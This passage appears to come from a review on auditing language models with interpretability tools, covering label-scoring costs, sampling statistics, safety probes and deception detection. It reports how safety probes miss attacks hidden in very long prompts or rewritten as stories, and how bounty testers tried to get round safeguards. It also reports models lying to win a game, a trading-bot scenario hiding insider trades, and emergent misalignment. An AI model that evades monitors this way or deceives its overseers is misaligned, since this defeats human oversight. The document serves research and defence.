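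Testing concepts therefore takes fewer judgments when the dictionary is large and the list of concepts is short, provided the concepts are fairly common or someone can supply examples. Labelling takes fewer judgments for a small set of units, such as a layer of 500 neurons, and for very rare concepts that people can find only by random reading. A catalogue of labels also requires no more judgments when a user thinks of a fifty-first concept, whereas a new search requires another 100,000.

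The 100 million judgments give only the precision of each label. Measuring recall for all the labels, at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, would take 100 billion. The 5 million judgments give both recall and precision on natural text, because the random texts also include the units' false alarms. That total should perhaps be 10 million, since the unit chosen by a search needs to be tested on fresh texts.

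### Shortcuts and their biases

Researchers rarely collect judgments on randomly sampled inputs. The 19 studies that Oikarinen and colleagues compared got their judgments from crowd workers, models, existing annotations, or generated inputs whose content was known from the prompt. Each of these shortcuts affects which occurrences of a concept are counted.

A language model can read every text and pass on to people only those likely to contain the concept, as Claude did in Anthropic's July 2024 study of recall. Suppose 100 of 100,000 texts contain the concept, and the model passes on 80 of them along with 1 per cent of the other texts. People then have about 1,080 texts to judge. But the measured recall leaves out the 20 texts the model wrongly rejected, which are probably unusual ones that a unit is likely to miss too. If the unit fires on 76 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, its recall is 80 per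 cent, but the researcher will measure 95 per cent. Spot checks of the rejected texts would have to be large to reveal the error, because only about one in 5,000 of those texts contains the concept.

Generating examples of a concept removes the need to search for them. When Tian, Tian and Hu had people check generated passages, most seemed indistinguishable from real ones, but a set of realistic passages can still contain the wrong proportion of each kind. Suppose a unit fires on 95 per cent of plainly worded weapon instructions and 30 per cent of veiled ones. If nine in ten generated examples are plain, its measured recall will be 89 per cent, but if half of the real ones are veiled, its recall in use will be 63 per cent.

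Existing annotations require no new judgments, but they cover only the concepts someone chose to mark, and they may not record absences. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had a language model tag 44 million chunks of text, then merged the tags into a library of 33,732 concepts. Each chunk's list contains concepts the model tagged, but nobody checked that the others were absent. When a detector correctly finds an unlisted concept, the detection is counted as a false alarm, which lowers the detector's measured precision. The researchers therefore didn't rely on such figures as absolute measures of quality.

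Another way to reduce the number of judgments is to balance the sample by whether the feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on up to 50 texts where the feature fires and 50 random texts where it doesn't. It also includes up to 50 texts where the feature doesn't fire but another with a similar decoder direction does, which might catch gaps like the one between the "sta" and "state" features. But researchers can't estimate recall from a balanced sample without correcting for how rarely the feature fires.

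The older practice of mixing a unit's strongest passages with random ones also means that a scorer could do well just by telling the two kinds apart, without knowing which words matter. Chen examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, which lists each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicted activity throughout those five passages, using neither their text nor the label, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order, so its simulations couldn't exploit it, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data.

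Importance sampling also favours the informative texts, but it corrects for doing so. If a text is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as it would be under random reading, its judgment counts for one twentieth as much. The estimate is then right on average, though it can be unstable. Suppose a small model sorts the 100,000 texts into 1,000 likely ones, with 80 occurrences, and 99,000 unlikely ones, with 20. People judge 500 from each group. They should find about 40 occurrences among the likely texts, and each counts as two. About nine times in ten they will find none among the unlikely texts, and will estimate 80 occurrences in total. If they find one, it counts as 198 and the estimate jumps to 278.

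### A crowdsourced test of labelling methods

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used importance sampling to test labels for neurons in image classifiers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at 15 images at a time and select those showing a given concept. Each set of 15 cost 6 cents, or 0.4 cents per judgment.

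A label's score was the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept's presence across the 50,000 images in a standard test set. Having three workers judge every image would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample wouldn't be enough, because it might include no images of a rare concept.

To choose images, the researchers rewrote the correlation as an average. Let a be the neuron's activation on an image and c the concept's presence, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then the average of a × c. Images where this product is large, in either direction, matter most, so the best plan draws each image with a probability proportional to the product's size. Nobody knows c before paying for judgments, so the researchers used an estimate, ĉ, from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase:

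probability of drawing an image ∝ |a × ĉ + 0.001|

The small constant lets images with a product of zero still be sampled. Each judgment is then weighted inversely to its image's probability of being sampled.

The plan needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same error, both in a simulation with known image categories and in a test with real workers on five neurons that had clear concepts, such as lizards. Sampling by activation alone saved less but was still much better than random sampling, so the method remains useful where no model like SigLIP exists.

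The next problem was mistakes. The workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which is disastrous for a rare concept. If 50 of 50,000 images show it, a worker who judged them all would correctly select about 44 and wrongly select about 6,500. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior probability that the concept is present and updates it with each vote. With an error rate of 13 per cent, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number:

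odds after voting = prior odds × 6.7^(yes votes − no votes)

If the prior is 1 per cent, two "yes" votes raise the probability to only 31 per cent, whereas a majority vote would have treated the concept as certain. If SigLIP's estimate gives a prior of 50 per cent, the same two votes raise the probability to 98 per cent.

This pooling reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five, but only with SigLIP's estimates as the priors. With a prior of 1 per cent for every image, it did about as well as a majority vote, so the reduction comes from combining SigLIP's estimates with the human ratings. The formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, although an image that misleads one worker may well mislead others, and its error rate comes from neurons with easy concepts.

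Together, these savings cut the cost by a factor of about 150. The main study cost $720, and the researchers estimate that it would otherwise have cost $108,000. It covered 100 neurons in each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), with labels from five methods. Two workers judged 90 images for each label, which cost 72 cents per label. The expected error in a correlation was about 12 per cent with SigLIP's priors and 16 per cent with a uniform prior.

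Linear Explanations chooses from a fixed list the concept that best fits the neuron's whole range of activations. CLIP-Dissect also matches neurons to a list, using the image-and-text model CLIP, and INVERT uses the image categories themselves. Describe-and-Dissect has language models describe the images that activate a neuron most, while MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test its hypotheses. The table shows the five methods' average correlations under each prior.

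| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, 1% prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that Linear Explanations is clearly the best. It came first in every column, but the version they tested had learned its labels using SigLIP, so SigLIP's priors may have favoured it. With the uniform prior, its lead over the runner-up shrinks to 0.02–0.03, and the standard errors of the averages are 0.01–0.02.

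The methods based on language models did no better than the simpler ones. The researchers suspect that these methods produce overly specific labels because they focus on the strongest activations, and that the quality of the labels varies more from neuron to neuron. The researchers expect these methods to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which more often have a single meaning. Labels that need expert knowledge may also have scored lower because the workers weren't experts.

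### Published prices

Language models cost far less than crowd workers. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), whose labels use a structured notation, estimates that labelling a dictionary of about 25,000 GPT-2 features would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, with $5 for writing the labels and $45 for scoring them. Scoring costs more because each label needs many judgments.

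Chen quotes cost estimates by Paulo and colleagues for scoring with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and compares them with the price of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The table converts these to a price per unit, and the last column gives the price for a million units.

| Task | Judge or writer | Date | Per unit | Per million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
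| One label, single attempt (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | GPT-4o mini | May 2026 | $0.0002 | $200 |
| One structured label (*Semantic Regexes*) | GPT-4o mini | October 2025 | $0.003 | $2,600 |
| One structured label (*Semantic Regexes*) | GPT-4o | October 2025 | $0.04 | $44,000 |
| Label tested and revised four times (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | GPT-4o mini | May 2026 | $0.006 | $6,100 |
| Detection, 100 passages (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 70B | 2025 | $0.006 | $5,900 |
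| Simulation, 100 passages (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 70B | 2025 | $0.04 | $36,000 |
| Detection, 100 passages (Chen) | Jev | October 2026 | $0.0006 | $580 |
| Simulation, 100 passages (Chen) | Jev | October 2026 | $0.01–0.02 | $9,300–22,000 |
| 180 judgments of images (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Crowd workers | 2025 | $0.72 | $720,000 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also project that testing and revising labels with GPT-5.4 would cost $0.124 per feature, or $124,000 for a million features. This may be too low, because the same projection gives $0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, a third of the cost they measured.

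The detection prices also give a rough cost for random reading, since detection involves judging whether a passage fits a description. At Llama's price, the 5 million judgments for 50 concepts would cost about $300. Having one crowd worker judge each text would cost $20,000, if texts cost as much to judge as images. For concepts that appear in 1 in a million texts, Llama's judgments would cost about $300,000. So using a language model to find moderately rare concepts is affordable without any shortcut, if its judgments are good enough.

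### How far machine judges can replace people

Judgments that take few resources make larger samples of texts possible, which would help with a problem that van der Ben and colleagues found in another score, purity. A language model grades how well texts fit a label, and purity measures whether the best-fitting texts activate the feature most. When the researchers drew new texts, the reliability of individual features' purity scores was about zero in both models (−0.01 and −0.08). The choice of texts accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation.

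A larger sample doesn't correct a judge's consistent mistakes, and these affect the two directions very differently. Suppose a judge is right about 99 per cent of the texts that contain a concept and 99 per cent of those that don't. If a unit's true precision is 0.9, the judge will put it at 0.892. But if the judge reads 100,000 texts, 100 of which contain the concept, it will mark 99 of those 100 along with 999 texts that don't contain it. A perfect unit, which fires only on the 100 real occurrences, would then seem to have a recall of only 9 per cent.

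People can repair most of this by checking the 1,098 marked texts. For 50 concepts, that means checking about 55,000 texts, which costs $440 at crowd prices with two workers per text. But if the workers are wrong 13 per cent of the time and both have to say yes, about 75 real occurrences and 17 false ones will remain for each concept, so a precise estimate would need more careful readers.

Published comparisons of machine and human judgments mostly cover whole units or methods, not single texts. Claude's scores in Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores. In the crowdsourcing study, an automatic evaluation by SigLIP ranked the five methods for the vision transformer in the same order as the workers, even with the uniform prior. Such agreement supports using a machine to compare methods, but it doesn't measure the machine's false-alarm rate on texts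 without the concept, the rate that matters for recall.

People don't always agree with each other either. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues reported a test of whether people could recognise the concepts in their library, whose names a language model had written. They took 100 concepts and listed the words most characteristic of each, using

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A word with a lift of 10 is ten times as common in texts with the concept as in texts generally. Nine people saw only these lists, named each one, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of 303 responses, 55 per cent were a 4 or 5, 27 per cent were a 3, and 17 per cent called the list incoherent or noisy. Differences between concepts accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the rest came from people rating the same list differently. Everyone agreed on whether the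 list was coherent for only 53 per cent of the concepts.

Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by a person in the first part | 3.50 |
| Borrowed from a concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Borrowed from a nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

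The model's name for a concept beat a person's in an estimated 62 per cent of comparisons. Its advantage was larger for word lists that people had found coherent, which suggests the model was describing a real pattern and not just writing fluently. However, the model had named the concepts from clusters of descriptive tags, while the people had only the lists. The concepts also came from tagged text, not from units found inside a network.

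The result is better evidence that a language model can name concepts than that it can judge whether a text contains them, although Madsen and colleagues take it as support for using a model as a judge on a large scale. Mistral Small did both tasks in their study, so it may overlook mistakes in its own labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* guards against this by having two models write labels and test each other's.

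Asking the same model again does not provide a second judge's independent check. When Chen had Jev score identical inputs twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.995, so averaging them would leave nearly all of Jev's mistakes in place. To trust a machine's search for a rare concept, a researcher needs to compare its answers with careful human ones, text by text. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the machine's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require it to judge about 3,000 texts without the concept and get them all right.

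## Auditing a model for a hazard named in advance

A company that wants to know when people ask its model for help with a cyberattack can name the hazard before anyone looks inside the model. Its auditor can therefore follow the usual concept-first steps of defining the hazard, collecting positive and negative examples, choosing a detector and scoring it on fresh examples. The auditor also has to decide how many false alarms the company can tolerate, set the detector's threshold accordingly and report recall at that threshold, then repeat the measurement under conditions absent from the detector's training data, such as much longer texts.

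Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, followed much the same steps for cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cybersecurity experts supplied short attack requests and hard negatives (harmless requests that resemble attacks), such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Hard negatives matter because attack requests look a lot like the everyday work of people who defend computer systems.

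### Setting the false-alarm rate

Suppose a model has a million conversations a day, 100 of which involve the hazard, and a detector catches 90 of those 100. With a hazard this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. A rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second, more careful check, but 0.1 per cent may be too high if it cuts the user off.

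To set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, an auditor can run the detector on 100,000 ordinary conversations and pick the value that 100 of them exceed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did something similar at Anthropic to compare detectors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then ran the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get round a model's safeguards. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the best linear probe, almost as few as against a fine-tuned language model, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Detectors with equal false-alarm rates on ordinary chat can therefore differ on hard negatives,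 so an auditor should report the two rates separately.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of errors. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. These weights reflect a judgment that occasionally flagging a borderline security question does little harm, while flagging ordinary users does a lot.

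Many studies report only the area under the ROC curve, which can be close to 1 even when the detector misses many harmful prompts. Suppose 90 per cent of harmful prompts score above every harmless one, and the other 10 per cent score just below the top 1 per cent of harmless prompts. The area is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999, but at any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, the detector misses at least one harmful prompt in ten.

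### The rule of three

If a detector catches every positive in a test, its miss rate could still be above zero. As with a failed search, the probability of no misses in n independent positives is (1 − m)ⁿ, where m is the true miss rate. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − m is about −m when m is small, the bound is roughly

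m = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 positives and no misses, the bound is 1 per cent. A few misses raise it quickly:

| Misses among 300 positives | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The bound holds only for cases like those in the test. If the 300 positives are 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and the detector catches or misses all the wordings of a request together, the auditor effectively has 30 examples and a bound of about 10 per cent. If the 300 are split equally among five conditions, such as five languages, the bound for each is about 5 per cent. If the auditor lowered the threshold until the detector caught all 300, the result is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on new cases.

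The bound on the miss rate also needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate. One probe from Kramár and colleagues missed none of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, but it flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts. Most of the published percentages fit a test set of 231 such attacks, which would give a bound of 1.3 per cent. However, the researchers placed attack requests at three positions in the long prompts. If every request appeared in all three, there were only 77 distinct requests, and the bound would be nearer 4 per cent.

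### When conditions change

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that were mostly program code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The first three columns of numbers are false-alarm rates, and the rest are miss rates.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts | Short hard negatives | Ordinary long prompts | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks over several turns | Attacks rewritten as stories |
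|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with a ten-token window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe using only the highest scores | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

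The linear probe missed about one short attack in seven but almost every long one, because averaging scores over all tokens dilutes the signal in a long prompt. Suppose a probe scores each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request at 4 and every other token at −1. It fires when the average is above zero. The average is 2.3 in a prompt of 150 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one that favours tokens it has learned to treat as important, but nearly a million other tokens can still outweigh them. The windowed version computes this weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short request stands out wherever it appears. Using only the highest scores goes further, but in a very long prompt some harmless token will often score high by chance, which explains the 44 per cent.

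A single summary figure would have hidden most of the plain attention probe's failure on long attacks. The probe missed 88 per cent of them, but its weighted error over the whole test was only 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the version with a window. The window did not help much with attacks disguised as stories. Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

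Kramár and colleagues report that their findings shaped the probes Google now uses in Gemini. They also recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 8 per cent of prompts, the combined error was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

Anthropic's system has a similar design. A linear probe monitors the model's activations during every exchange, and suspicious exchanges go to a fine-tuned language model for a second check. Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. They don't report how many of those flags were mistakes, but even if they all were, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05 per cent.

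Anthropic has since included probes in the safeguards for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cybersecurity chapter in the model's system card (April 2026), the probes monitor three categories of use, and Anthropic restricts access to vetted partners.

People who want to defeat a detector search for cases it misses, so a bound calculated from a fixed collection of cases doesn't apply to them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also ran a bounty programme that paid testers to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. However, such results depend on who is attacking. Testers in the bounty programme had also found no such method against an earlier version of the system, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable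 effort and automated tools.

### Features and probes on harmful requests

These systems use probes trained on labelled examples. Anthropic had earlier considered autoencoder features for the same job. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained some classifiers on features and others on the original activations to recognise prompts about biological weapons. The training prompts were synthetic. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, the feature classifiers had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the activation classifiers. On prompts written by people, the activation classifiers did slightly better. The researchers had also trained the autoencoder on extra biology text, which helped the features. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that much of the advantage of features in such comparisons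 disappears when the ordinary methods can also use the whole text.

Features were more useful for inspecting the training data. One of the features that pushed the classifier towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be more common in the harmless prompts. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier classified almost all of them as harmless. The classifier trained on activations had learned the same spurious correlation, but its weights did not show this in a readable form.

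In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features would help a detector work on unfamiliar prompts. The detector had to flag harmful intent in a user's request, whether or not the model complied. They created hard negatives by wrapping harmful text in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The final test used new prompt sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks. They expected a few well-chosen features to do better than a probe on this test, because a probe has thousands of weights that can pick up spurious correlations.

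The linear probe instead generalized better than the autoencoder's features. On Gemma 2 9B, it reached an area under the curve of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature couldn't separate even the training examples well. Combinations of five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The dictionary was also missing some of the information, since a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction had an area about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one on the original activations.

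The researchers suggest that this result may have occurred because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or because the autoencoder failed to learn the right ones. In either case, a user who needs to detect harmful intent is worse off. The team decided to put less work into autoencoders.

Here too, features revealed a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before training the probes, so the linear probe's score is partly due to the autoencoder. They add that other methods might also have found the difference.

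### Searching the labels for "deception"

An auditor with no examples of the hazard can search for its name in a catalogue of labelled features. This is quick, and it works if some feature both has the right label and fires on the hazard. But a feature accurately labelled "deception and betrayal" may fire on stories about traitors and can easily miss a model's own lies, because the text of a lie may contain nothing about deception.

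DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried such a search in *The Secret Agenda*. They wrote a game in which the model secretly leads one of two parties and wins if the other players elect it president. Just before the vote, the other players demand to know which side it is on. All 38 models tested in the main version of the game lied at least once.

The researchers then looked up Gemma Scope features with labels about deception and checked whether they fired on the lies. Four features, including "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech", did not fire in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy fired reliably. They also used a commercial tool to turn more than 100 hand-picked features of Llama 3.3 70B up or down, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model generally went on lying, although the same tool could stop it from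 mentioning bananas.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but it made the model's answers barely coherent. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Turning up one for people falling for tricks could make the model lie where it otherwise hadn't.

The study is a pilot, with 2 to 30 games per model in the published results, and the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win. It doesn't report how often each feature fired. It also lacks the most useful comparison, between a model saying "I am a Liberal" when its role makes that true and saying it in the same game when its role makes it false. Because the wording is identical, a unit that fires only on the false statement would be a much better candidate than any feature chosen for its label. Finding one would still require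 searching all the units and testing the result on new games.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also searched without using feature labels. They gave a model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, then ranked features by how much their activation differed between responses where the model made the trade and responses where it refused. The two groups of responses separated fairly clearly in plots, and the top features had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". Searching the labels for "deception" would not have found these features. But making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the features may have tracked differences in the wording of the prompts. The researchers didn't test the features on new prompts.

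### When the hazard is hard to label

The audit procedure assumes that somebody can tell which examples are positives. Experts can usually agree on what counts as a cyberattack request. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. Whether a statement is an example depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, and the text alone isn't enough to determine either.

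Some apparent deception may be a reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. One way to find out is to change what the listener knows and see whether the behaviour changes. A reflex would continue even when the listener already knows the truth, whereas a poker player stops bluffing once the others have seen the cards.

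The model may also be playing a part. In one test of honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance and described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it who was likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model takes the scene for fiction, it may no more intend to deceive than an actor does. The same doubt applies to the lies in *The Secret Agenda*.

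Instructions may also change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini said it was Qwen and maintained this under questioning, whereas in the honesty test it readily dropped its roles when told to stop. They think Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case its answer was honest.

Probes for deception inherit these problems. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained linear probes to detect it. According to Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, these did better than probes on autoencoder features. In one scenario used in this line of work, the model plays a trading bot that hides its use of inside information from its manager. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda question whether the model is deceiving strategically or playing a role the prompt assigned.

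Labelling errors can make measured recall too low or too high. Suppose 60 of 300 examples labelled positive are role-play, and a good detector fires only on the 240 real cases. Its measured recall is 80 per cent, although it found every real case. If all 300 are role-play, a detector of fiction could flag every one. The rule of three would then put the miss rate at 1 per cent or less, even though the test contained no real cases of the hazard.

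Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss several ways round the problem. An auditor could look for statements the model knows to be false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but this still requires evidence of what the model believes. The model's written reasoning sometimes sets out a plan to deceive, which makes the label clear, but a detector tested only on such cases may be recognising the written plan and fail when there isn't one. Researchers can also train a model to hold a known false belief, though they must then check that the training worked. Cases from ordinary use avoid artificial prompts but have even more possible explanations. The three researchers consider all of these approaches valuable, but none sufficient. An auditor can at least record how each positive came about and report recall separately for role-play, reflexes and cases with a stated plan.

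More testing of the model's outputs won't necessarily supply the missing examples. A model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model without it, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They favour adding evidence from probes and from interventions on activations, but nobody can measure a probe's recall on hidden deception without examples of it.

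### Detecting a hazard and correcting the behaviour

Even a reliable detector doesn't give an auditor a way to fix the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues studied this gap between detecting and fixing in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), using 400 medical cases. Doctors judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B to assess each case and say what to do. By their original count, it recognised 65 of the hazards, or 45 per cent. A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982.

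Basu and colleagues overstate the case when they describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. They subtract a detection rate from an area under the curve, and because these are different measures, the result has no clear meaning. The original count also relied on key phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed answers that gave the same advice in other words. With a better count, the model recognised 73 per cent of the hazards.

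The probe's score may be inflated too. A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those did. A probe that detected only who wrote the text would have an area of about 0.83. The study doesn't report the probe's score within either group, so it is unclear how much of the remaining performance comes from recognising hazards.

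The attempts to correct the model's misses changed its activations while it wrote new answers to the cases it had missed. A useful method has to correct missed hazards without making the model miss hazards it had already caught. The first row of the table covers Steerling-8B, a second model, which computes its answers partly from a list of named concepts. The other rows cover Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
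|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting 20 hazard-related autoencoder features to higher values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding the direction from missed to caught cases, standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same direction, ten times the strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 missed hazards and lost 29 detections, so the chosen concepts had no special effect. The strongest intervention on Qwen produced a net gain but left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers also derived its direction from the same cases they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new cases.

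The most striking result is that the autoencoder produced no corrections in 79 attempts, even though 3,695 of its features had a statistically reliable association with hazards. The rule of three puts its success rate below about 4 per cent, and the study's own method gives a bound of 4.6 per cent. These bounds apply only to this autoencoder, which was a poor one. The researchers trained it on the 400 cases alone, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, far more than usual. A better autoencoder might give more control. Still, the result fits what Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, where features that matched a concept well often gave little control over it.

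Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. This would avoid having to correct the model, but it would first require measuring the probe's recall on real patient messages at a false-alarm rate staff could handle. The study has only 12 real messages with a hazard, so even if the probe caught all 12, its true miss rate could be as high as 22 per cent.

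## Auditing a model for hazards nobody has listed

Suppose a new model slips advertisements for a dessert brand into its answers. An auditor with perfect detectors for weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm would miss them. Adding more detectors helps only if someone thinks of the right concept. A broad concept such as "harmful intent" doesn't solve this, because nobody can give its detector examples of a hazard they haven't thought of.

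Feature-first work can begin without a name for the hazard. The auditor collects transcripts in which the model behaved oddly, finds the units that are more active there than elsewhere, and labels them afterwards. If nothing looks odd, the auditor can run the same prompts through two versions of the model, such as before and after a round of training, and rank the units by

change = average value in the new version − average value in the old version

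An unexpected label near the top of the ranking may point to a hazard nobody had listed. Peng and colleagues recommended autoencoders for this kind of discovery. But some labels will rank near the top even when nothing is wrong with the model, and an auditor might have found the same hazard more easily by reading transcripts or training data.

Software can also pick out unusual inputs. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, grouped harmless prompts by their autoencoder features and flagged new prompts that were far from the nearest group. Their simplest version used no harmful examples and reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.94 on six models. A linear probe trained on harmful examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. An older distance measure that ignores these groupings reached 0.76 to 0.91, so the grouping added fairly little. The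 method only shows that a flagged prompt is unusual, so someone still has to check whether it is harmful.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that other bad training data had the same effect. They trained one model on incorrect car maintenance advice, and when they asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

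To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, they used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts likely to bring out the misbehaviour, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the 10 features that made its answers most malicious without making them incoherent.
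3. Label those 10 by reading the texts that activate them most.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

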